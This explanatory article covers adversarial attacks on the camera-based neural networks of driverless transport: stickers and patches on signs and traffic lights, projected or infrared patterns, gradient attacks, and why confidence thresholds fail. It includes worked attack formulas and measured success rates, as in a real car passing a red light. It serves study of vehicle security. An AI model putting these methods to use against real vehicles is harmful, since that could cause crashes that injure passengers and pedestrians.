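# Attacks on the cameras of driverless trains, trams, buses and taxis, and the crashes they could cause

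## What do cameras check in a driverless train, tram, bus or taxi?

Driverless public transport carries passengers in vehicles that nobody on board drives. The oldest form is the automated metro, which dates from around 1980, and the newest is the robotaxi, a driverless taxi that passengers order by phone. Driverless trams, buses and main-line passenger trains are rarer, and much of the work on them is still research and trials.

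A human driver spends much of a journey looking at signals and signs, at the track or road ahead, and at the doors before pulling away. In many driverless designs, cameras take over this work and the images are interpreted by a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training on many examples rather than following rules a programmer wrote. Visual verification is an automatic check, made from camera images, that a condition for safe movement holds, for instance that the track is clear or that a signal shows proceed. A camera records whatever is in front of it, so a person with no access to the vehicle's computers can still try to influence the check by changing the scene. How much this matters depends heavily on the kind of vehicle, because some driverless trains do not rely on a camera for permission to move.

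### From the image to the brake

Suppose a train is running on an open line and a person is standing on the rails ahead. The cameras first capture a stream of still images. Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues (2023) mounted six colour cameras, infrared cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) on the front of a rail vehicle to make *OSDaR23*, a public collection of railway recordings from Hamburg. They recorded ten images a second. At that rate, a train travelling at 80 km/h moves a little over two metres between images.

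Each image goes to a detector, a neural network that draws boxes around the things it has learned to find. The detector gives each box a class, such as "person" or "signal", and a score, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. A wrong answer can still get a high score because of how neural networks learn.

A tracker then links the boxes from one image to the next, so that the person in image 40 and the person in image 41 count as the same person. In *RailVQA*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a detector and a tracker in this way for trains. For the detector, they retrained YOLO26m, a compact general-purpose model, on railway scenes. The tracker, ByteTrack, joins two boxes when they overlap enough and their motion is consistent. The output for each image is a list of boxes, each with four coordinates, a class and an identity number that stays the same over time.

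The list alone is not enough to decide whether to brake. A person on a platform and a person on the rails can look much alike to a detector, but only the person on the rails is in danger. Tagiew and colleagues therefore treat collision prediction as a combination of obstacle detection, distance estimation and track detection. An object counts as an obstacle only if it lies inside a tube-shaped space that follows the track ahead and has the width and height the train needs. The software must also predict where a moving object will be when the train arrives.

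The planner then compares the predicted paths and sends a command to the brakes or, on the road, to the steering as well. A train can only whistle and brake, and Tagiew and colleagues put its braking distance at about five times that of a road vehicle. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration, so a car at 80 km/h that brakes hard, at 7 m/s², stops in about 35 metres, and a train at the same speed would need roughly 175. In the studies that Tagiew and colleagues collected, human train drivers noticed a person at a median distance of 240 metres by day and less than 60 metres by night. At the daytime distance, the train could stop with about 65 metres to spare, which it covers in three seconds at full speed. At the night-time distance, it could not stop in time. A system that replaces the driver has to work with the same braking distance, so an attack that only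 delays a detection may be enough to do harm.

Errors in one stage can affect the stages after it. If the detector misses a person in a single image, the tracker can carry the box forward from earlier images. If it misses the person in every image, the tracker has no box to carry forward, and the planner computes a path as if no one were there. Zhang and colleagues describe one such chain, a research system that is some way from use on a working train. Its last stage is a large multimodal model, a model related to chatbots that accepts images as well as text and recommends an action in words. The test consisted of questions about 10,000 images and 584 video clips and did not involve a moving vehicle.

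### The checks and their wrong answers

Five visual checks can make a vehicle start, stop, steer or speed up. An error in any of them can let the vehicle move when it should not, or hold it back unnecessarily.

| Visual check | Wrong answer that permits movement | Wrong answer that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal aspect (the indication a signal shows) | The system reports "proceed" at a stop signal, and the train or tram runs into a section that another may occupy | The system reports "stop" at a proceed signal, and the vehicle brakes or waits |
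| Road sign | The system reads too high a speed limit or misses a stop sign, and the bus or taxi goes too fast or enters a junction without stopping | The system reads a limit or stop sign that does not apply, and the vehicle slows abruptly |
| Obstacle on track or road | The system misses a person or vehicle, and speed stays as it was | The system reports an object that is not there, and the vehicle brakes or, on the road, swerves |
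| Own track at a switch | The system follows the wrong branch in the image, and overlooks an obstacle or signal on the branch the train will take | The system brakes for an object on a track the train will not use |
| People at doors and platform edge | The system misses a passenger in the doorway, and the doors close or the train leaves | The system reports a passenger who is not there, and the doors stay open |

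If the software misreads a switch, it searches the wrong part of the image for obstacles and signals. The mistake does not change the train's route, because the train follows the rails whichever way the switch is set.

On lines with several parallel tracks, the software must work out which signal belongs to its own track as well as read the signal's colour. *Railway Track Specific Traffic Signal Selection Using Deep Learning* (Ritika, Mittal and Rao, 2017) describes an early attempt at General Electric. The program first found the rails in the lower part of the image, then inferred where the signal for that track should stand, usually on the left but on the right for the rightmost track. Over 150 km of line, it found 234 of 247 signals (94.7%) and made 24 false selections. Many of the early errors occurred when a neighbouring track lay so far to the side that it fell outside the strip of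 image the program examined, so the program looked for the signal in the wrong place. Enlarging the strip cut these errors from 17 to 7.

The rates are nearly a decade old and came from a project that was partly about making an inventory of trackside equipment, but the source of the error is less likely to be out of date. A system can read every colour correctly and still pass a red signal because it has picked the green one next to it. This can happen without an attack, but an attacker could also exploit it.

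Images of people on the track are hard to collect. For *RailGoerl24*, Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) filmed amateur actors at a German test centre, including one lying across the rails and one in a kangaroo costume. The train always moved away from the actors for their safety, and there are no night recordings. The resulting 12,205 images are useful for training a detector to recognise people in odd positions, but none were filmed from a train approaching a person, which is the case that matters most. The paper also mentions RailEye3D, a separate set of platform images intended mainly for safe door operation.

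### Grades of automation on rails, levels on the road

Railways rank automation by Grade of Automation (GoA), from GoA0 to GoA4. At GoA0 there is no automation and the driver runs on sight, as tram drivers commonly do in the street. At GoA1 the driver still controls the train and follows signals, but a technical safeguard steps in if the driver misses one. At GoA2 a system accelerates and brakes the train while the driver stays in the cab. At GoA3 there is no driver, but an attendant is on board. At GoA4 the train runs without crew.

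The Grade of Automation (GoA) scale classifies trains by which tasks staff still perform, not by how the equipment does the rest. A GoA4 train may therefore have no forward-looking camera that affects its motion.

Road vehicles have a different scale, published by the standards body SAE International, that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Robotaxis and driverless buses belong at Level 4, where the system does all of the driving within stated limits, such as a set of mapped districts or certain kinds of weather. If it cannot continue, it has to bring the vehicle to a safe state, usually a controlled stop, without relying on a human to take over. A Level 5 system would drive without those limits.

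### Permission by data link and permission by camera

Most automated metros use Communication-Based Train Control (CBTC), so no camera has to read signals. Trains send their positions over a data link to computers beside the line, which calculate how far each train may go and send back that limit, called a movement authority. A train protection system applies the brakes if the train exceeds it.

A camera also doesn't have to confirm that a metro's track is clear. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* that restricted access and platform doors allow this to be assumed. Railway engineers call such a line a "horizontal lift", and Tagiew and colleagues conclude that it needs no computer vision on board. Some stations lack platform doors, however. In an older count by UITP, the International Association of Public Transport,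 85% of stations on automated lines had platform screen doors (reported in International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*). The others need another way to keep people off the track or detect them there.

Metros of this kind can fail badly, but their weak points are in equipment other than cameras. Washington's metro switched off automatic operation after a fatal collision in June 2009 and took 15 years to restore it. Railway Gazette's *Rail automation news* attributes the collision to a failed track circuit. Track circuits detect trains electrically through the rails, so a deceptive poster would not have affected them.

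Main-line railways, by contrast, have level crossings, open platforms and long stretches without a fence. Many already send movement authorities to the cab through the European Train Control System, the main-line counterpart of CBTC, so a camera there need not read the signals. It must still check for obstacles on the track, which movement authorities don't cover. On lines without cab signalling, a driverless train would need to recognise signals too. Bätz and colleagues add that its sensors must detect passengers' behaviour, vegetation that grows into the train's path and blocked tracks.

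A tram in the street meets the same pedestrians, cyclists and cars as a bus but, like a train, cannot steer around them.

In ordinary traffic, no outside authority tells driverless buses and robotaxis when they may move, so they have to detect traffic lights, signs and empty road for themselves. Many robotaxis also carry lidar, radar and a detailed map, which may make up for a camera error. But lidar and radar measure shape, distance and speed, so the vehicle depends on its cameras to tell a red light from a green one unless the light also transmits its state by radio.

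### Where driverless services run in late 2026

Metros are the most widespread driverless service by length of line, and they depend least on cameras. UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) counted 2,279 km of driverless (GoA4) metro at the end of 2023, or 11% of all metro length. These lines were in 60 urban areas, up from 13 in 2000.

China's fully automated urban rail has since grown from 1,486 km at the end of 2024, by Hou's count, to 2,073.8 km on 30 June 2026, an increase of about 40% in eighteen months. The 2026 total covers 71 lines in 25 cities, and 1,925.2 km of it runs at GoA4, according to China Association of Metros figures reported by Xinhua (毛 and 包, 2026, *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁*). China alone is now close to the world total of 2023, so the world figures of around 2,300 km that still circulate are almost certainly too low. One appears in RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential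 of Automated Metro*, which dates from 2026 but relies on an analysis from February 2024.

On main lines, driverless passenger service is still being tested. The Dutch operator NS and the manufacturer CAF completed automated-operation trials in late 2024. R2DATO, a large European project on main-line automation, closed with an event in the Czech Republic on 3 and 4 June 2026, according to its funder, EU-Rail. Freight is further along in remote Western Australia, where the mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless ore trains on a 1,700 km network, according to Railway Gazette's *Rail automation news*.

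Cameras matter most in robotaxis, and robotaxi services are growing fast. Waymo, the American market leader and a sister company of Google, gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. In 2026 it reported more than 500,000 a week, and it now serves 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. State data support that order of magnitude. California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), or roughly 357,000 a week in that state alone. Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June (El Español, 2026, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*).

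The largest comparable service in China and elsewhere is Baidu's Apollo Go. According to company results summarised in *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), it was present in 30 cities by October 2026, and its vehicles had driven more than 390 million km autonomously by the end of that month. The 30 cities include places where Apollo Go is only testing, such as London, and the "autonomous" kilometres may include some driven with a safety driver, so the total is not directly comparable with Waymo's.

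Robotaxis provide few rides compared with public transport as a whole. Half a million rides a week is 26 million a year, while the world's metros, with and without drivers, carried 58 billion passengers in 2023. Neither the metro counts nor the robotaxi figures include driverless buses or street trams.

### Words for the attacks

Spoofing means presenting a sensor with something false that it registers as real, such as a life-size photograph of a pedestrian beside a bus lane. The photograph might fool a human driver too, at least for a moment.

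An adversarial input is an object or image that someone has used calculations to design so that a neural network misreads it. To a person, it may look like meaningless blotches or like nothing unusual. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern of this kind that covers only part of the scene, such as a sticker on a speed-limit sign along a bus route. A confident misrecognition is a wrong answer that the network gives a high score, so it passes the threshold meant to filter out doubtful answers.

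Attacks also differ in how they change the list of objects that the detector passes on. A hiding attack removes a real object from the list, as when a person on a tram track wears a pattern that keeps the detector from drawing a box around them. A creation attack adds an object that is not there, such as a projected figure that makes a robotaxi brake on an empty road. An alteration attack keeps the object on the list but mislabels it, so that the planner receives a main-line stop signal as a proceed signal. Hiding tends to keep a vehicle moving and creation tends to stop it, but a false proceed signal put up where no signal stands would be a creation attack that sets a train in motion.

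Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows its inner workings and can compute how each change to an image would change its output. For example, a railway laboratory can do this when it attacks its own obstacle detector. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge. An outsider targeting a robotaxi whose operator keeps its network secret can watch how the cars react, or can prepare the attack on a different network and hope it also works on the robotaxi's.

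Real cases may fall between the two. Zhang and colleagues started from a publicly available detector and retrained it largely on RailSem19, a public set of railway images. Ritika and colleagues adjusted only the last layer of a published network to recognise tracks. Anyone can obtain the same public networks and images and build a closely similar system without seeing the original. It is hard to judge from outside how far this applies to vehicles in service, since their operators seldom disclose what their networks were built from.

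## Why can a neural network be wrong and confident at the same time?

A detector calculates the score for each box from pixel values. The score looks like a probability, but anyone who can change the pixels in the right way can change it. The arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand in a small case.

### From raw numbers to "95% confident"

Take a network that looks at a railway signal and has to choose between "stop" and "proceed". For each image it computes one raw number per class, called a logit, which can be of any size, positive or negative. A final step called softmax turns the logits into positive scores that add up to 1. If the logits are z₁ to zₙ, the score of class k is

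exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

With two classes, the scores depend only on the difference between the logits. The margin, m, is the logit for "stop" minus the logit for "proceed", and the score for "stop" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 2 gives 88% and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Many detectors, including the YOLO family, apply this two-class formula to each kind of object separately ("person" or "no person"), so the same arithmetic holds for them.

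The formula does not guarantee that a network will be right 95 times in 100 when its confidence is 95%. That property is called calibration, and researchers have to check for it on images whose correct labels they know. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition, that 80 of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Calibration describes a network's answers across a large group of images, and the result of a check holds only for images from the same source as those checked. If a railway photographed 10,000 signals and found its network perfectly calibrated on them, it still would not know whether to trust the network's confidence on a signal that someone had tampered with, because the collection included no such signal.

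The neural networks of 2017 often failed even the ordinary check of whether their confidence matched their accuracy. Guo and colleagues tested a network with 110 layers on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, and measured an average gap of 16.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. They attributed the gap to the way networks are trained. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can still improve its training result by raising its confidence in those labels, so its confidence keeps rising after its accuracy has stopped improving.

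They also found a repair that takes little computation. Called temperature scaling, it divides all logits by one number chosen on a separate set of images, and it cut the gap from 16.5 points to 1.3. But it never changes which class ranks first. If a tampered signal has a margin of −3, which means 95% for "proceed", dividing by 2 gives −1.5, and the network still outputs "proceed", now at 82%.

Later studies of ordinary images show that neural networks are no longer overconfident as a general rule. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image classifiers and found the newest designs among the best calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that some newer networks are underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of images from ImageNet, a collection of over a million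 photographs in 1,000 classes, but its confidence scores were too low, with an average gap of 9.4 points.

The confidence of neural networks used on railways may still become less reliable as image quality falls. Hekler and colleagues retrained the newer designs on medical images and saw this pattern again on skin photographs, where accuracy fell too. They suspect that the good calibration on ImageNet came from training on huge numbers of similar pictures. Railway image sets are small and specialised, so a railway detector probably resembles the medical case more closely. Recalibration isn't a safe remedy, because temperature scaling widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by 3.4 points for EVA, another of the newer networks, on the most heavily corrupted images.

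### The attacker's problem

Poor calibration explains some confident errors, but an attacker does not depend on it. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes a search for confident mistakes in classifiers. All the classifiers had first been calibrated with temperature scaling, to rule out poor calibration as the cause.

An attack is also a search, with the difference that the attacker makes the image instead of waiting for a bad one to turn up. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, state the problem formally. Let x be the original image, δ the change, t the wrong class the attacker wants and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel. The attacker must

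choose δ so that the score of t on x + δ is as high as possible, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can lower the score of the right class instead. The limit is different for an adversarial patch, because the attacker can set pixels inside the patch to any value a printer can produce but cannot change pixels outside it.

Trying out changes at random would take far too long, since even a small image has thousands of pixels. The gradient gives the attacker a direction. Suppose that making one pixel slightly brighter raises the score for "proceed" a little, and making another brighter lowers it. The gradient is the list of these effects, one number per pixel. To raise the score, the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive number and darkens every pixel with a negative one, each by the full ε:

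new image = x + ε · sign(gradient).

This one step is the best possible attack on a network that only adds up weighted pixel values. A deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so stronger attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and trim the result whenever it exceeds the limit.

An attack uses the same calculation that trains the network, but adjusts the image instead of the weights. Anyone with the software and a copy of the network therefore has most of what a white-box attack needs. Without a copy, the attacker can estimate useful changes from the scores the system returns, or from its decisions alone.

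### Ten thousand small pushes

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard argument for how changes too small to notice can overturn a network's clear answer. The argument can be checked with small numbers.

Suppose the signal reader is linear: it multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get the margin. The image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The margin is +2, so the network answers "stop" at 88%. The weights are small, with a mean absolute value of 0.05. The attacker now changes every pixel by 0.01, up where the weight favours "proceed" and down where it favours "stop". Each pixel moves the margin by only 0.0005 on average, but all of them move it the same way:

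0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5.

The margin falls from +2 to −3, and the network answers "proceed" with a score of 95%, which is higher than the right answer's score before the change. Few people would notice a change of 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and with weights of roughly equal size the margin typically moves by about 0.05, a hundredth as much. A camera system can therefore pass every test with grain, drizzle and poor light and still be fooled by a calculated change of the same size.

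The same sum applies to a patch, which changes fewer pixels but changes each one more. If a patch covers 500 of the 10,000 pixels and can change each by 0.5, the shift is 0.5 × 0.05 × 500 = 12.5, more than enough to overturn the answer. This is why an attacker in the street, who cannot change every pixel, can compensate with strong colours in a small area.

Real networks are not linear, so the sum is only a guide to how they behave. Goodfellow and colleagues used the single gradient step to alter images of handwritten digits. A small deep network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The changes were large enough to see, but people could still read the digits easily. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a similar network misclassified 87% of the altered images, with an average confidence of about 97%.

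### Patterns that survive in the street

In those tests the altered image went straight into the network as a file. A pattern printed on a sign reaches the network through a lens, at an angle, in whatever light there is. As a bus moves from 50 metres away to 10, the sign becomes five times as wide in the image. An attack calculated for one exact arrangement of pixels usually fails when the arrangement changes.

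Expectation over transformation is the standard answer to this. The attacker stops asking for the highest score on one image and asks for the highest average score over many simulated views of the same pattern. If p is the pattern and τ stands for one combination of distance, angle and lighting, the problem becomes:

choose p so that the score of t, averaged over many values of τ, is as high as possible.

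The software draws a batch of random views, computes the gradient for each and uses the average to adjust the pattern. A fleck of colour that works only head-on from 12 metres helps in very few views and does harm or nothing in the rest, so it counts for little in the average. Broad shapes and colour contrasts that raise the score from most positions remain. The pattern is usually weaker in any single view than one made only for that view, but the camera on a moving vehicle captures many views.

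The method protects the pattern only against conditions that the attacker simulated. Glare on a wet sign, or a camera with unusual colour processing, may still stop the pattern from working.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a method of this kind in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They vary size, angle and light when calculating the patch, and penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels because printing and photography blur fine detail. They measured the patch's effect in mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector finds and labels objects. Without the smoothness penalty, the score of one detector, Faster R-CNN, rose from 29.3 to 37.8, so the patch was weaker. The scores of two other detectors hardly changed. These figures come from digital images. For their printed patches, they show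 example photographs but give no success rates.

### Attacks made on one network and used on another

Black-box attacks often rely on transfer: an image made to fool one network frequently fools another with a different design or different training images.

Zhu and colleagues calculated their patch using two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tested it on a third, SSD, which they had not used in the calculation. The test images were everyday photographs with the patch pasted onto the objects. A plain white patch gives a fair comparison, because any patch hides part of the object. On YOLOv5, the score was 53.8 with the white patch and 23.6 with the adversarial one, a drop of 30 points. On SSD, it fell from 52.1 to 32.1, a drop of 20. The patch was therefore about two-thirds as effective on SSD as on YOLOv5 in this test.

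The tests did not include a railway detector. Retraining a public detector on railway scenes, as in *RailVQA*, may make attacks transfer to it less well, but how much less would have to be measured.

When an image made to fool one neural network also fools another, the second network tends to be less confident. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made deceptive images with one network and tested them on a second that differed only in its random starting weights. The second network gave the same label to 64% of the ImageNet images, but only 6% scored above 99% on both networks, and some had not reached 99% on the first network either. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on the label for only about a fifth of the images. A strict confidence threshold can therefore catch some attacks made on a different network, although an attacker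 can try to overcome this by designing the attack on several networks at once, as Zhu and colleagues do.

### High scores for meaningless images

Most of the images in that experiment showed no recognizable object. Nguyen and colleagues began with random images, made small random changes, and kept whichever versions got higher confidence scores. After fewer than 50 rounds, a digit-reading network gave scores of at least 99.99% to images that looked like static. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds the median score was 22%, though 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image above 99%. Regular patterns of stripes and shapes worked better, with a median of 88%.

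AlexNet is now outdated. Its top guess was wrong on more than 40% of ordinary test photographs, and no one would put it in a vehicle today. But these results showed that a network can give a high score to an image that doesn't resemble the object. A false signal or pedestrian in a creation attack therefore need not look like one to a human passer-by.

Researchers later found a reason in how many networks are built. These networks use units called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and behaves linearly in each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if you multiply almost any input by larger and larger numbers, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100%. This happens because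 the outermost regions extend forever, and the gap between that class's raw score and the others keeps growing within them.

Hein and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values can't grow forever. They therefore scaled up random noise until the networks were confident, then cut the values back to valid brightness. Normally trained networks still gave between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images scores above 95%. Recalibration can't fix this, because it only adjusts the logits after the network has computed them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that changing the network's design by adding a suitable extra class prevents the runaway scores. However, the proof only covers inputs far from the training data, which excludes a stop sign with a small sticker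 on it.

### Why do such inputs exist?

Researchers disagree about the cause, and the answer affects what an operator should do. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable because they are too nearly linear, so many small changes to an image add up, as in the worked example. As evidence, they point to the success of attacks that use a single gradient step, which would be unreliable if the score changed direction sharply close to the image. The transfer of errors between networks also supports their explanation. When a deep network and a simple linear one both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, which suggests that the deep network had learned something close to the linear one. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a network whose units respond only near particular stored points. It misread 55% of the altered digits, but its average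 confidence in those errors was 1.2%. However, networks of that kind learn poorly.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this linear explanation "generally accepted". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its basic assumption by computing exactly where a network switches from one linear region to the next along a straight line through an image. If the explanation were strictly true, the original and attacked images would lie in the same region. They did not, and the network crossed into new regions more often in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This rules out the strict version, but a looser one may still be true, because a score can change slope many times along a line and still rise most of the way, and the adding-up argument needs little more than that.

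A competing explanation is that the network has learned features that really do predict the right label but are easy to disturb, such as a faint texture common in one class. People ignore the texture, so they don't notice when an attacker swaps it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered images so that a network misread them, labelled each image with that wrong answer, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified many ordinary, unaltered images correctly. It could only have learned to do this from the alterations, so they must have contained useful information. The deceptive images made by Nguyen and colleagues also support this explanation. Their "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water but no starfish shape, and different networks often accepted the same image.

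Others blame a shortage of training images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that, in a simple mathematical model, resisting small hostile changes takes far more examples than ordinary accuracy does. Nguyen and colleagues found a hint of this in practice when AlexNet proved harder to fool about dogs and cats, the animals it had seen the most pictures of. But they also suggest that the reason may instead be that ImageNet has so many breeds of dog. A picture that scores high for one breed will score fairly high for similar breeds too, and softmax then splits the confidence between them.

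These accounts can all be partly true. The experiment with the wrong labels seems the most direct evidence, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. If the explanation it supports is right, a railway that trains its network on another million ordinary images of its signals will make the network more accurate, but the network will still rely on fragile features, because those features will predict the labels in the new images too.

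### Why a threshold does not stop an attack

A confidence threshold rejects answers with low scores, but the attacks described here search for images that score high. Hein and colleagues tested normally trained networks on four standard sets of small images. When they set the threshold to pass 95% of genuine images, 99% to 100% of attacked images also passed. On CIFAR-100, average confidence was 75% for genuine images and 99.9% for attacked ones, so raising the threshold would reject genuine images first. The attacks were white-box and altered image files, so they show the best a well-informed attacker can achieve, and a sticker seen from a moving tram will do less well.

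In the worked example, a stricter threshold does little to stop the attacker. To push the score for "proceed" just above 50%, the attacker must change each pixel by slightly more than 0.004. If the operator requires a score of 99.9%, the attacker must change each pixel by 0.018, which is still less than 2% of the brightness range. The stricter threshold also makes the train stop at a genuine proceed signal that the network scores at 88%.

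In obstacle detection, a high threshold helps the attacker. An attack that hides a person succeeds once the person's score drops below the threshold, without making the network confident in a wrong answer. If the detector scores a person on the track at 88% and the threshold is 50%, the attacker in the linear example again has to change each pixel by about 0.004. With a threshold of 80%, 0.0012 is enough. Lowering the threshold to 20% means the attacker needs 0.007, but it also makes the train brake for more shadows and posters.

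## How can signs, signals and obstacles be faked or hidden in the street?

An attacker in the street has to put something in front of the camera, shine light on it, or disturb the camera while it records. Almost all experiments so far used cars or small robots, so they apply most directly to robotaxis and driverless buses, and less to street trams, which often have their own signals.

### Printed and projected imitations

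The simplest attack is to put up a copy of a real sign or obstacle, such as an unauthorised speed-limit sign or a life-size photograph of a person. The attacker does not need to calculate anything or know how the detector's neural network works. The detector is trained to recognise images of people, so in a sense it is correct to give the photograph a high score. The error occurs later, when the planning software treats the photograph as a person in danger.

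A stored map helps software reject some fakes. *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) tested a research car whose software compares the traffic lights it detects with their positions on a map, and the software filtered out lights that did not exist. A map is less help with pedestrians and roadwork signs, which can appear anywhere. Measuring distance can show that a pedestrian printed on a billboard is outside the lane, but it can't expose a free-standing figure on the road, because the figure is where it appears to be.

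Projected images leave nothing behind for investigators to find. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, mention earlier attacks that projected images too briefly for people to notice. Longer projections are easy to see. The method suits dusk and night because daylight makes projected images fainter. The best-known trials used cars on general sale.

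### Patches on signs, roads and traffic lights

A patch can make a real sign pass for a different one. In the classic experiment, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues computed a pattern of black and white stickers that made a neural network classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. To people, the sign looked vandalised. They computed the pattern using both simulated views and real photographs of signs at different distances and angles. The attack was white-box, meaning that they had access to the network's internal workings.

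In the stationary test, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The network, trained on 17 common American signs, read "speed limit 45" every time, but its confidence averaged only about 62%. In four of the 15 photographs it was below 50%, so even a lenient threshold would have rejected those answers. A second network, trained mostly on German signs, misread a sign with a separate set of stickers from 12 of the 15 positions, and did so with high confidence, averaging about 90%.

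They then filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet away, and tested every tenth frame. The first network misread the stop sign as the speed limit sign in 84.8% of those frames, and the second in 87.5%.

These rates overstate the attack's success in one respect, because the researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand before giving it to the network. When they cropped less carefully, the average success rates fell to 70% and 60%. A vehicle has to find the sign itself, using a detector. Eykholt and colleagues cite work from the same year in which detectors resisted such patterns, but they also report that an improved version of their own method later fooled detectors. No vehicle acted on the networks' answers in any of these tests.

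Traffic lights are harder to attack because they hang out of reach and change colour. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore placed a printed patch under the light, where a poster might hang on the pole. The patch had to make the detector read red as green while keeping its box in roughly the right place, since a misplaced box would fail the comparison with the map. The attack was white-box, meaning that it relied on knowledge of the detector's inner workings. The patches changed the detector's answer on image files from four public collections.

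The patches worked less well when printed. In one outdoor test with a portable roadwork light, a patch that had made the system detect a green light in digital images only stopped it from detecting the red one. This is much less useful to an attacker, because a vehicle whose map shows a light there can treat the failure to detect one as a reason for caution.

The last test is one of the few in which a full-size vehicle drove itself under attack. The research car, based on an Audi Q5, approached traffic lights on a closed test site at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Its software combined detections over time and checked them against the map. Where several lights applied to the car, attacking one had no effect because the software relied on the others. Under a bright, clear sky, the patch barely lowered the software's confidence that the light was red. Under cloud, it sometimes made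 the software read red as green, and the car drove on without slowing down.

As the car got closer, the attack began to fail. Within about seven metres, the software sometimes recognised the red light, and the car switched between holding its speed and braking fully. Within two metres, the software always recognised the light, but too late for the car to stop before the line, and the car came to rest inside the junction. At 30 km/h, for example, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about five metres to stop.

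Pavlitska and colleagues give no success rate for these drives and call the effect inconsistent. The best patch was much larger than the light it hung under, so people would see it, though they might take it for an ordinary poster. The experiment shows that one printed patch can make an automated car pass a red light, but only at a junction with a single light, in suitable weather, and if the attacker has full knowledge of the detector.

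Patches can also affect steering. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which patterns that looked like dirt on the road misled lane detection. This is a risk for a bus or taxi that follows painted lines, but not for a tram.

### Invisible light and lasers

Camera sensors can detect near-infrared light, which people cannot see. A filter in front of the sensor can block it, but according to Zimmer and colleagues, carmakers often leave the filter out because it costs money and makes the camera worse in poor light. An attacker can then shine an infrared pattern on a sign and change what the camera records, while the sign looks normal to passers-by. The researchers' equipment cost less than US$50.

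Their black-box attack uses only the network's scores. They calculated ten patterns for each of five effects and tried them on real signs, first with a stationary camera in a car park and then from a passing car.

| Intended effect | Stationary camera | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
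| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any sign read as any other | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The first column gives the share of patterns that worked, while the other two give the share of video frames, so the attack did not necessarily get stronger when the car moved. The researchers avoided higher speeds for safety reasons. They measured the network's output on the recordings, not how a vehicle would have reacted.

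The indoor tests varied the camera's distance from the sign between four and nine metres and shifted it half a metre to either side of its usual line. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time from most positions, but only 50% of the time from one. It also often worked without knowledge of the target network. Patterns calculated on one sign-reading network fooled another, of a different design, in 56% to 77% of cases. For hiding signs from detectors, the figure was about 93%.

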